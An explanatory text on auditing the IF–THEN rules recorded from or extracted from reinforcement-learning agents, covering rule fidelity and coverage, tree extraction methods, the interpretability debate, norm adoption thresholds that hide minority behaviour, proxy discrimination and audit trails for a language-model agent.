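In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested how far rules recorded from neural agents can be trusted. Liu trained eight networks on each of two standard control tasks, with a different random start for each network. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a point per step, up to 500. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a target height and loses a point per step, down to −500.

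Liu's method turns each agent's training log into a *rule bank*:

1. Before training, a program acts at random in the task. For each measurement in the state, it finds three cut points that split the observed values into four equally common ranges. All eight agents share these cut points.
2. The ranges divide the states into cells. CartPole has four measurements and therefore 4⁴ = 256 cells, while Acrobot has six measurements and 4,096 cells.
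3. As an agent trains, an observer logs its states and actions and counts the actions in each cell. The *confidence* of a rule is the share of the most common action in its cell.
4. The observer keeps the rule IF cell THEN action if the agent took the action there at least eight times and the confidence is at least 0.70.

A cell with a 70/30 split, like the berry example, just qualifies for a rule, and the bank omits the other 30%, while a cell with a 69/31 split gets no rule. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more of the agent's behaviour without a rule. In a pilot with a threshold of 0.90, the rules applied to 0.4% of one agent's steps and 7% of another's.

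With the 0.70 threshold, each CartPole agent had 100 to 145 rules. On average, the rules applied at 47.7% of steps in new episodes and matched the network's action at 88.7% of those steps. Multiplying the two averages gives a fidelity of roughly 42%. Part of the mismatch may come from the log, which covers all of training, including early actions from when the network behaved differently.

### Five kinds of evidence

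Liu separates five kinds of evidence about an agent, because success with one doesn't guarantee success with another.

| Evidence | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace fidelity | Did the agent do what the log says? | All 2.9 million replayed steps matched |
| Description | How well do the rules summarise the conduct? | In CartPole, 47.7% coverage and 88.7% agreement where a rule applied |
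| Behavioural agreement | Do two agents act alike in new states? | 51.4% agreement for one pair |
| Provenance | Which rule, from which agent, produced a decision? | The checker traced the decisions to their sources |
| Causal explanation | Why did the agent choose this action? | Not established |

*Trace fidelity* concerns the log rather than the rules. Liu's checker repeats each recorded action from the same starting conditions and compares the results exactly. Each log entry also contains a code computed from the previous entries, so the codes no longer match if someone edits the log later. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log, the checker rejected the copy at the first step. These checks can't show that the log was recorded honestly or that the policy was good.

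In Liu's system, provenance identifies which rule produced each decision made by a policy that combines the agents' rules. It doesn't show why the original network acted as it did. Causal evidence requires an intervention, such as changing one condition while keeping the others fixed. Liu intervened in a separate game, where one program sees a private label and sends a message to another. Replacing the message changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average, which is strong evidence that the message caused the action, but only in this game.

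Liu proposes six measures for scoring a system: trace integrity, exact compression of the log, rule coverage, behavioural agreement, the quality of combined policies, and the reliability of models that estimate future reward. Liu argues against averaging them, and the results support this. For example, the logs passed every integrity check, but the models of future reward failed badly in both tasks.

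### Similar rules, different conduct

Liu compares two rule banks by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of rules they share divided by the number of distinct rules across both banks. For one pair of CartPole agents, the overlap was 0.58. The two banks gave the same action in all 77 cells for which both had rules.

Liu then tested both networks on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's episodes. The networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of the states. Predicting the most common action of the agent that had visited each state would have been right 51.3% of the time.

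The individual actions help explain this. In its own states, each agent pushed left and right about equally often. The second agent pushed in one direction all 5,000 times when tested in the first agent's states, and the first agent pushed in the opposite direction 4,994 times out of 5,000 when tested in the second's. Each agent had learned to balance in the states it usually visited, and the two evidently visited very different states.

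The cells were probably too coarse to show the difference, as Liu acknowledges. The cut points come from random play, which usually ends with the cart still near the middle. The outermost ranges therefore probably include many positions that only trained agents reach, and a rule can be correct for the part of a cell that one agent visits but wrong for the rest.

The two agents also differed in skill, despite the overlap in their rules. One balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, while the other dropped it after about 131. An auditor who compared only their rules could have mistaken them for similar agents.

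However, Liu compared only one pair of agents in one task. This is enough to show that agents with similar rules can behave differently, but not how often they do. The result is also compatible with the 88.7% agreement between rules and networks, because that figure compares each agent's rules with its own network. The comparison between agents is more relevant to norms, because RAWL·E identifies an emerged norm by checking whether agents hold the same rule.

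### When the recorded actions aren't the ones the agent will take

During training, Liu's networks picked actions at random, according to the probabilities they assigned. After training, they always took the most probable action. The training log therefore included many actions that the finished agent would never take.

Liu found out how much this mattered by combining all eight agents' rules into one policy. In each state, this policy follows the matching rule with the highest confidence. If no rule matches, it averages the networks' scores for each action and takes the action with the best average. For comparison, Liu tried picking a matching rule at random. The table shows the average scores in Acrobot, where −500 is the worst possible score.

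| Actions used to build the rules | Highest-confidence rule | Random matching rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn at random during training | −443 | −187 |
| Most probable action | −142 | −234 |

With the original rules, following the most confident one was much worse than choosing at random. After the rules were rebuilt from the networks' most probable actions, following the most confident one was better. Coverage stayed at about 95%, so the improvement came from the actions in the rules. In CartPole, the same change slightly lowered the score, from 206 to 191, so recording rules the way they will later be used doesn't always improve performance.

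Each Acrobot network scored −500 when it took its most probable actions. The combined rules scored −142, so they control the arm better, but this is not evidence that they describe any of the networks well. In CartPole, the combined rules scored 42 points more than the agent with the best training score, but four of the eight agents reached the maximum of 500, so Liu treats the gain as exploratory.

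In another experiment, Liu made CartPole agents obey their own rules during training. Coverage rose from 47.7% to 76.1%, while agreement where a rule applied fell from 88.7% to 67.6%. Multiplying these averages gives an apparent rise in fidelity from about 42% to 51%, even though the rules had become less reliable. A report on a rule record should therefore give coverage and agreement separately. About 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps at which a rule had forced the action. The agents couldn't produce evidence against a rule they had to follow, and the program never withdrew a rule.

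### Extracting rules from a trained policy

A designer can also query the finished network instead of relying on its training log. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), approximating an opaque model with a simpler one goes back at least to work by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik in the mid-1990s. For agents, the simpler model is often a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Each path through the tree is an IF–THEN rule with its conditions joined by "and".

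The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, fits a tree to the states that the network visits and the actions it takes there. This can fail once the tree controls the agent. If the tree has a 5% chance of deviating from the network at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing 50 steps without deviating is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A single deviation can lead to states that the network never visited, for which the tree had no training examples.

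*DAgger*, an older method for learning by imitation, addresses this by letting the tree act, asking the network what it would have done in the states the tree reached, and refitting the tree with the new examples. VIPER, a well-known 2018 method for extracting trees, adds weights. For a state s, the weight is

w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from s. The weight is large when a bad action would be costly. VIPER therefore tolerates mismatches where the choice makes little difference to the reward, which is sensible for performance but may hide harmless habits.

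Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared these methods by producing about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. DAgger worked better than behaviour cloning. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the original network's reward, but on simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average.

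The right sample of states for testing the tree depends on whether the tree or the network will control the agent. If the tree will replace the network, its accuracy matters in the states that the tree itself reaches. If the network will stay in control and the tree only describes it, the tree's fidelity in the states the network reaches matters more.

### What recent extraction methods achieve

By 2026, extracted policies could perform very well on some tasks. Qian and colleagues extracted trees that almost exactly matched the scores of two networks in the game Ms. Pac-Man. Unfortunately, the trees are hard to interpret because their tests use 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. One rule amounts to

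IF F13 > 0.81 ∧ F7 ≤ 1.97 ∧ F11 ≤ 20.08 THEN action 7

In LunarLander, the measurements include speed and angle, so the conditions have a clear physical meaning, but fidelity and reward diverged. The table compares two imitations of the same network. Logistic regression scores each action with a weighted sum of the measurements.

| Imitation | Fidelity | Reward, as a share of the network's |
| --- | --- | --- |
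| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That is reasonable when choosing a replacement for the network, but in an audit it would favour the wrong model, because an imitation that earns twice the network's reward must act differently from it in situations that affect the reward.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from agents whose actions are quantities, such as how hard to accelerate. Each rule pairs a region of the state space with a formula for the action. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the agent's network. One of them sets the acceleration to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is position and v is velocity. Across nine tasks, the rules generally performed at least as well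 as those from older methods and usually contained fewer numbers. Rules that matched the network more closely didn't always earn a higher reward, because small errors accumulate.

The largest of these tasks had 17 measurements and six quantities to control. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used language models to judge how understandable the rules were and left a study with people for future work. The models' ratings are weak evidence of how well people would understand the rules, because language models' ratings of explanations didn't predict what people learned in Ai and colleagues' circuit experiment.

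Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that extracted trees are often still too complex to understand. Their method makes small cuts to the tree and reruns the policy after each one to check its reward. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, extract a simple policy from experience collected earlier, which helps when testing an unfinished copy would be costly or dangerous.

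### Rules that are the policy

When the rules choose the agent's actions, as they do in a SIGA, they match its behaviour because there is no separate network whose output could differ from them. A reader can still misunderstand how the rules combine.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, train a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. Their method, SYMPOL, adjusts the tree's tests and actions to increase reward, much as ordinary training adjusts a network's weights. The agent acts using the same tree that people read. The table shows average rewards on four tasks, where higher is better.

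| Policy | CartPole | Mountain Car | LunarLander | Pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 500 | 95 | 241 | −191 |
| Tree extracted from a network | 476 | 96 | −150 | −854 |
| Tree trained directly | 500 | 94 | −57 | −323 |

Marton and colleagues also measured the *information lost* in producing a readable tree by comparing the trained model's reward with the final tree's. The effect size was very large for extracted trees, at 2.5 for those in the table and 3.4 for smaller ones, and near zero for directly trained trees. This measures lost reward rather than mismatched actions, but it shows how badly a small extracted tree can represent a capable network.

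The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes, or roughly 25 rules. The extracted trees in the table averaged 292 nodes, or nearly 150 rules, and VIPER's can have 1,000 nodes. Even 25 rules is more than twice the number in the longest set that Lage and colleagues tested on readers.

Reading one of the trees revealed a fault in an agent that had solved its task. The agent had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal, which was always in the top right corner during training. According to the tree, the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal. It got stuck when Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with random positions, it headed for the goal. The neural networks had the same fault, which would have been harder to notice. An extracted tree might also have revealed it, since extraction lost almost no reward on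 this task, but the reader would have had to trust that the tree matched the network.

### The dispute over built-in interpretability

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case against relying on extracted explanations. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so in practice an explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are. Someone looking for faults must also check both the explanation and the original model.

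Rudin also objects that even a high-fidelity explanation can use different features from the model it explains. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An auditor could make the same mistake about a berry agent. If nearby neighbours are usually hungry, the rule IF neighbour near THEN throw may predict the agent's actions well even though its network responds only to hunger. The auditor could test this by moving a well-fed neighbour closer.

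Rudin therefore recommends models that people can understand from the start, and denies that such models are generally less accurate when the data have meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that many models may perform about equally well on the same problem, so a designer can look for a readable one among them.

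The main reply is that control tasks can be much harder than such predictions. In LunarLander, which Kohler and colleagues count as solved only at a score of 200, the directly trained tree scored −57 and the network scored 241. Scale is another obstacle. In the Atari game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, none of the small policies they extracted could solve the game. These included small neural networks, so readable rules weren't the only problem.

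Networks don't always perform better, though. Kohler and colleagues found that a tree gave the best balance of reward and simplicity in Pong, while a small network did in LunarLander. They conclude that no type of policy is best for every task. The evidence supports Rudin's recommendation where a readable policy performs well enough, which a designer can only find out by testing one.

Extraction can also produce the built-in interpretability that Rudin wants. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest deploying extracted rules in place of the network, possibly after further training. The network is then used only to derive the rules, and their performance matters more than their fidelity to it. If the rules perform too badly to replace the network, it stays in control, and the designer needs to know the rules' coverage and fidelity in the conditions where the agent will work.

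## Auditing a society's learned norms

Once a society's habits are in IF–THEN form, a designer can look through them for norms that nobody intended. A full audit has five steps:

1. List the rules by adoption and by use.
2. Look for preconditions that single out a group of agents.
3. Compare the rules with those of societies trained under different rewards.
4. Trace any suspect rule to the cases that produced it.
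5. Change the reward, the training or the rule, then train and record the society again.

The designer should check the rules' fidelity first, since a fault in an inaccurate rule may not be a fault in the agents.

Adoption and use can rank the same rules differently. If each of the four berry agents has thrown one berry under the same conditions, the throwing rule has 100% adoption and four uses. If one agent has eaten 20 berries while its neighbour starved, the eating rule has 25% adoption and 20 uses. The eating rule is probably more worrying, but only the throwing rule would enter the norm base. Woodgate and colleagues' program also trims the norm base every five steps, so a designer should save each agent's behaviour base while the simulation runs.

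### What the adoption threshold hides

Suppose that 100 agents forage for berries, 92 of them tall and 8 short. The short agents have learned to leave a bush whenever a tall agent is near, while the tall agents stay and pick. All 8 short agents follow the rule

IF short ∧ at a bush ∧ tall agent near THEN leave

The short agents' habit has 8% adoption, so it never enters the norm base. The tall agents' habit, IF at a bush ∧ tall agent near THEN pick, has 92% adoption and does enter. A designer who reads only the norm base would conclude that the whole society picks berries in this situation, although no short agent does.

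Larger groups have the same problem. Only short agents can follow a rule about short agents, so its adoption can't reach 90% unless they make up at least 90% of the society. If 89 of 100 agents were short and all 89 followed the rule, it would still be missing.

Agrawal and colleagues count compliance instead of use, which creates a different error, because an agent to whom a norm never applies arguably complies by default. On that reading, the rule IF short ∧ at a bush ∧ tall agent near THEN pick has 92% adoption, because all the tall agents comply. It would count as an emerged norm even though every short agent does the opposite.

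One remedy, which is the author's own proposal and untested, is to count adoption only among the agents to whom the precondition applies:

conditional adoption = (number of agents that follow the rule) / (number of agents for which its precondition has been true)

| Rule | Applies to | Followed by | Adoption | Conditional adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF at a bush ∧ tall agent near THEN pick | 100 | 92 | 92% | 92% |
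| IF short ∧ at a bush ∧ tall agent near THEN leave | 8 | 8 | 8% | 100% |
| IF at a bush ∧ tall agent near THEN leave | 100 | 8 | 8% | 8% |

The last two rules describe the same conduct, but the measure detects it only when the precondition mentions height. In the capabilities harvest, tall and short agents can reach different berries, yet none of the published norms mentions height. A designer who knows which agents are short can still detect the conduct by calculating adoption separately for each group, which gives the last rule 100% adoption among short agents and 0% among tall ones.

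Conditional adoption can also be high by chance. A rule that has applied to one agent once will score either 0% or 100%. The designer should set a minimum number of agents and of cases per agent, and give the counts beside the percentage. An agent should count as following a rule only if it takes the action in most of the cases where the precondition is true.

### Conditions that stand in for a group

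A precondition can single out a group without naming it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* calls this *proxy discrimination* and gives the example of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI did not officially process ethnicity or gender, but it used place of residence, household size and welfare benefits, which in practice served as proxies for vulnerable groups. The authorities also used it only in poor neighbourhoods. Removing a sensitive feature from the data is therefore not enough to make the rules neutral.

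To look for proxies, a designer can compare how often a precondition is true for each group. For example, the condition "own plot has few berries" might be true of 7 of the 8 short agents (88%) but 9 of the 92 tall ones (10%). A rule with this precondition would affect short agents about nine times as often. The agents may be responding to the berries and not to height. The designer could check this by moving some tall agents to poor plots. If those agents then behave like the short ones, height isn't the cause, but the designer still has to decide whether the unequal effect is acceptable.

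*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* also describes how a proxy could become a norm among welfare agencies' AI agents. One agent labels a citizen "high risk" and passes on the label without the data behind it. Other agents treat the label as a fact and check the citizen more often. More checks find more irregularities, which seem to confirm the label. This is a forecast, since the researchers knew of no multi-agent systems in use in welfare. But it suggests that a designer should audit the labels agents receive from one another as well as the rules they apply.

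### Comparing societies

In the phone simulation, ignoring strangers' casual calls emerged as a norm in the selfish society but is not in the published list of norms for the pragmatic one. Comparing the two suggests that the weight agents gave to other people's payoffs produced the norm.

Gaps in a list of norms can be as informative as the norms. The pragmatic agents that couldn't explain their actions developed separate norms of ringing for family, friends and colleagues, but none of ringing for strangers. They may have treated strangers worse without having any norm that mentions strangers.

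Differences between societies can also arise by chance. Liu's eight agents on each task learned from the same rewards, yet the average Jaccard overlap between two agents' rule banks was 0.56 in CartPole and only 0.10 in Acrobot. Two of the Acrobot agents both had rules for 98 conditions, but their rules recommended different actions in 77 of them. If those two agents had been trained under different rewards, a designer could easily have blamed the rewards for the difference.

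The designer therefore needs several training runs under each reward, and should look for differences between rewards that are larger than the differences between runs with the same reward. Woodgate and colleagues tested each society in 2,000 episodes, which evens out chance events during testing but not differences between training runs. They don't report how many training runs they did.

### Tracing a rule to its cases

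Each of Liu's rules stores the identification numbers of the steps that produced it, so an auditor can retrieve those steps from the log. A RAWL·E rule stores only a count, a reward and an age, so the designer can't find out who received the berries thrown under a norm such as IF high health THEN throw. With a full log, the designer might discover that most went to one well-fed neighbour.

The log needs to contain the whole state, including features that the view leaves out, because those features may explain a suspect rule. The auditor can also search the log for a case in which following the rule did harm. This is probably safer than judging the rule by its wording, because readers of logical rules tend to approve bad ones.

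Tracing can show when a habit began and whom it affected. To test whether a particular reward produced the habit, the designer has to change only that reward and retrain.

### Why a common norm may not be a good one

Adoption figures do not show whether agents ought to follow a norm, because a description of how things are does not by itself imply how they should be. This is the *is–ought problem*, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume. Woodgate and colleagues use it to criticise methods that teach agents to cooperate by appealing to existing behaviour or preferences. If the existing norms are unethical, such methods risk spreading them. For example, a newcomer would learn by watching the foragers above that short agents should give way to tall ones.

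Woodgate and colleagues respond by taking a standard from moral philosophy. Their argument can be set out in three lines:

1. Agents ought to improve the position of the worst-off.
2. Throwing a berry to a starving neighbour improves the position of the worst-off.
3. So agents ought to throw the berry.

The conclusion follows because the first premise already contains an "ought". But the designer chose that premise, and a different choice can reverse the verdict on the same norm. Suppose one norm leaves four agents with 5 days of food each, while another leaves one agent with 4 days and the other three with 9 each. Maximin favours the first norm because its minimum is higher (5 days instead of 4), while utilitarianism favours the second because its total is higher (31 days instead of 20). We can't determine from the recorded rules which principle is right.

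The choice of principle also affects the evaluation. Woodgate and colleagues justify measuring the lowest well-being by appeal to Rawlsian ethics, the theory they built into the agents. A higher minimum is therefore useful for showing that the agents serve the principle, but it can't support the principle itself. However, total well-being also rose significantly in the allotment harvest, so a utilitarian could approve of the RAWL·E society there too.

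Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about ethics, that principles can conflict and that a principle can have unintuitive results. They recommend using several principles, which would reveal disagreements, but someone would still have to decide how to resolve them. The strongest argument for their approach is that people can challenge a stated principle. An agent that copies its neighbours also follows a standard, but nobody has had to state or defend it.

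### Norms without an obvious purpose

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that a norm with no direct benefit can help a group learn to enforce a useful one. A designer who removes norms that seem useless, such as the bans on moving while facing east that emerged in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, may therefore make it harder for agents to learn to enforce useful ones.

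In the simulation, eight agents at a time collect berries worth 4 points each. The berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and from then on each berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. Because of the delay, agents struggle to connect the harm with the colour.

Agents can also punish one another with a beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour. Whoever then hits it with the beam receives 35 points, a net gain of 15. Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

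Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first became better at punishing offenders and then learned to avoid the taboo berry. The populations with two taboos ate more taboo berries than those with one early in training but fewer later, even though they had twice as many to avoid. They were also better at avoiding poison. Some populations with a single taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, which didn't happen in those with two.

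Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. The second taboo gives agents more chances to learn how to punish, and they punish both offences in the same way. The effect on the group's total reward was more limited, with a clear advantage only in the middle of training. One likely reason is that even a correct punishment leaves the group with a net loss of 20 points.

The environment supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show that groups develop silly norms because those norms are useful. The benefit also depends on punishment, and Oldenburg and Tan's agents don't punish each other, so their ban on moving while facing east can't have helped in this way.

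If a silly norm helps agents learn to enforce other norms, removing it before training could do harm, while removing it afterwards might not. The designer could test both. Some norms also have a purpose that their followers don't know. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when cooking maize. People who do this generally can't explain it except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal.

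### Correcting a norm

Editing a stored rule changes conduct only where rules choose the actions, so in RAWL·E it would only make the record wrong.

An edit to the rules of Agrawal and colleagues' phone agents takes effect, but it may not last. If a designer deletes the rule for ignoring strangers' casual calls, the agent may begin to answer them. But each answered call still leaves its user worse off, and the agent still creates new rules and learns from rewards, so a selfish agent would probably relearn the deleted rule. To make the change permanent, the designer has to stop the learning, protect the edit or change the payoffs.

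For a neural agent, the usual remedy is to change the reward and retrain, which requires the designer to give good conduct a numerical value. RAWL·E's sanction, for example, makes helping the worst-off agent worth half as much as eating a berry. Woodgate and colleagues note that combining different aims on one scale allows such comparisons to be made implicitly, and they suggest adding explicit measures to prevent unethical outcomes. After retraining, the designer should repeat the whole audit, because the agents may have replaced an obvious condition with a proxy.

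Another option is to make the network follow a rule during training, as Liu did in CartPole with each agent's own rules. All four agents that had reached the maximum score without the rules did worse with them, while three of the other four improved. The table gives the eight agents' average scores.

| Training and testing | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No enforced rules | 327.0 |
| Rules enforced in training and testing | 271.6 |
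| Rules enforced in training, then switched off | 225.1 |

The last row suggests that the networks had come to depend on the rules. One reason is that a network learns nothing from a step when a rule forces its action. Liu's training method adjusts the network according to the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, which is zero when that probability is fixed at 1. Rules forced the action in 37% to 74% of training steps. If a designer enforces a corrected rule in this way and then switches it off, the network may not have learned the new habit. However, Liu enforced old habits rather than corrections, so a well-chosen rule could have a better effect.

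### Revisions that agents request

Agents can also report problems themselves. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, built a system that revises written norms while the agents are running. It works as follows:

1. An agent that runs into a problem reports what it did, what happened and what it expected.
2. A "synthesiser", an agent responsible for a group of ordinary agents, passes up to seven recorded states to an inductive logic program, which proposes a revision.
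3. The other synthesisers vote on it. Each checks whether its own agents could carry out the action under the new norms.
4. If a majority agrees, an agent called the Oracle compares the revision with a list of unacceptable changes and makes the final decision.

Morris-Martin and colleagues tested this with eight agents exploring two rooms, in eight runs per problem.

| Problem | Correct revision | Successful runs |
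| --- | --- | --- |
| The first agent in a room gets a penalty | Delete the rule | 6 |
| The rule that records an agent's presence in a room is missing | Add the rule | 5 |
| A room's capacity limit also applies to meetings | Add an exception | 8 |
| The first agent gets a penalty, and another rule has an impossible condition | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 |

The failures came from missing information, because each synthesiser has access only to its own agents' data. In three runs, the researchers had to stop revision tasks that never finished. In the capacity problem, some tasks produced proposals to delete the limit, and the Oracle rejected them.

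This method is better than an adoption threshold at catching problems that affect only a few agents. The penalty for arriving first affected at most two agents at a time, but their complaints were enough to start a revision. An audit that considered only widespread habits might have missed the penalty.

The test of collective approval was weak, however, because there were only two synthesisers, so one of them decided the majority vote. The agents also assume that faulty norms cause any violation they encounter. They always obey the norms in force, so a revision changes their conduct immediately, whereas a neural agent would need retraining or some other reason to comply. Designers keep considerable control, since they mark which rules the program may revise and provide the Oracle's list.

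### Audit trails for written rules

When designers write the rules, a program can record which ones it applied to each decision. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes such a system for a language-model agent that runs continuously. The operator writes a file of commitments, which can't change while the agent is running. Before certain actions, the system scores how far the action departs from what the operator wants. If the score is high enough, the system compares the concerns about the action with the operator's commitments, using fixed rules of priority. It then gives a verdict and lists every rule that fired.

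In one example, someone asks the agent to send an unreviewed report to an outside client without the operator's approval. The system describes the request with two propositions and compares each with three commitments. One of the six comparisons finds no conflict, and in the other five the commitment has a higher priority. One of these commitments is at the "legal" level, which triggers a prohibition, so the agent refuses. An auditor can follow the decision from the propositions to the refusal.

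The list also makes mistakes easier to find. In Brady's second example, a request to research AI regulation ranks below the same legal commitment, yet the verdict is to allow it. Brady explains that the prohibition applies only when a request overrides a commitment. But the commitment also ranked higher in the first example, so the two examples seem to apply the prohibition differently. In practice, the research request would probably score too low to reach this stage.

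Brady checked all 7,056 possible pairs of propositions and found that the priority rules gave exactly one result for each. This tests the rules' consistency but not their safety. The deployment evidence comes from one operator over 23 days. The rules also apply only after the request has been turned into propositions, so if a language model misjudges the request when scoring it, the rules can produce the wrong verdict even when applied correctly.

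A record of learned rules can reveal habits that no commitment addresses. Suppose a Springdrift agent habitually writes more helpful emails to large clients than to small ones. If no commitment mentions client size, no rule will fire and the list won't reveal the habit. A program that recorded the agent's behaviour could find the habit if its data included client size, though it couldn't show why the agent had it. The operator could then write a commitment against the habit, and later verdicts would show when the system applied that commitment.
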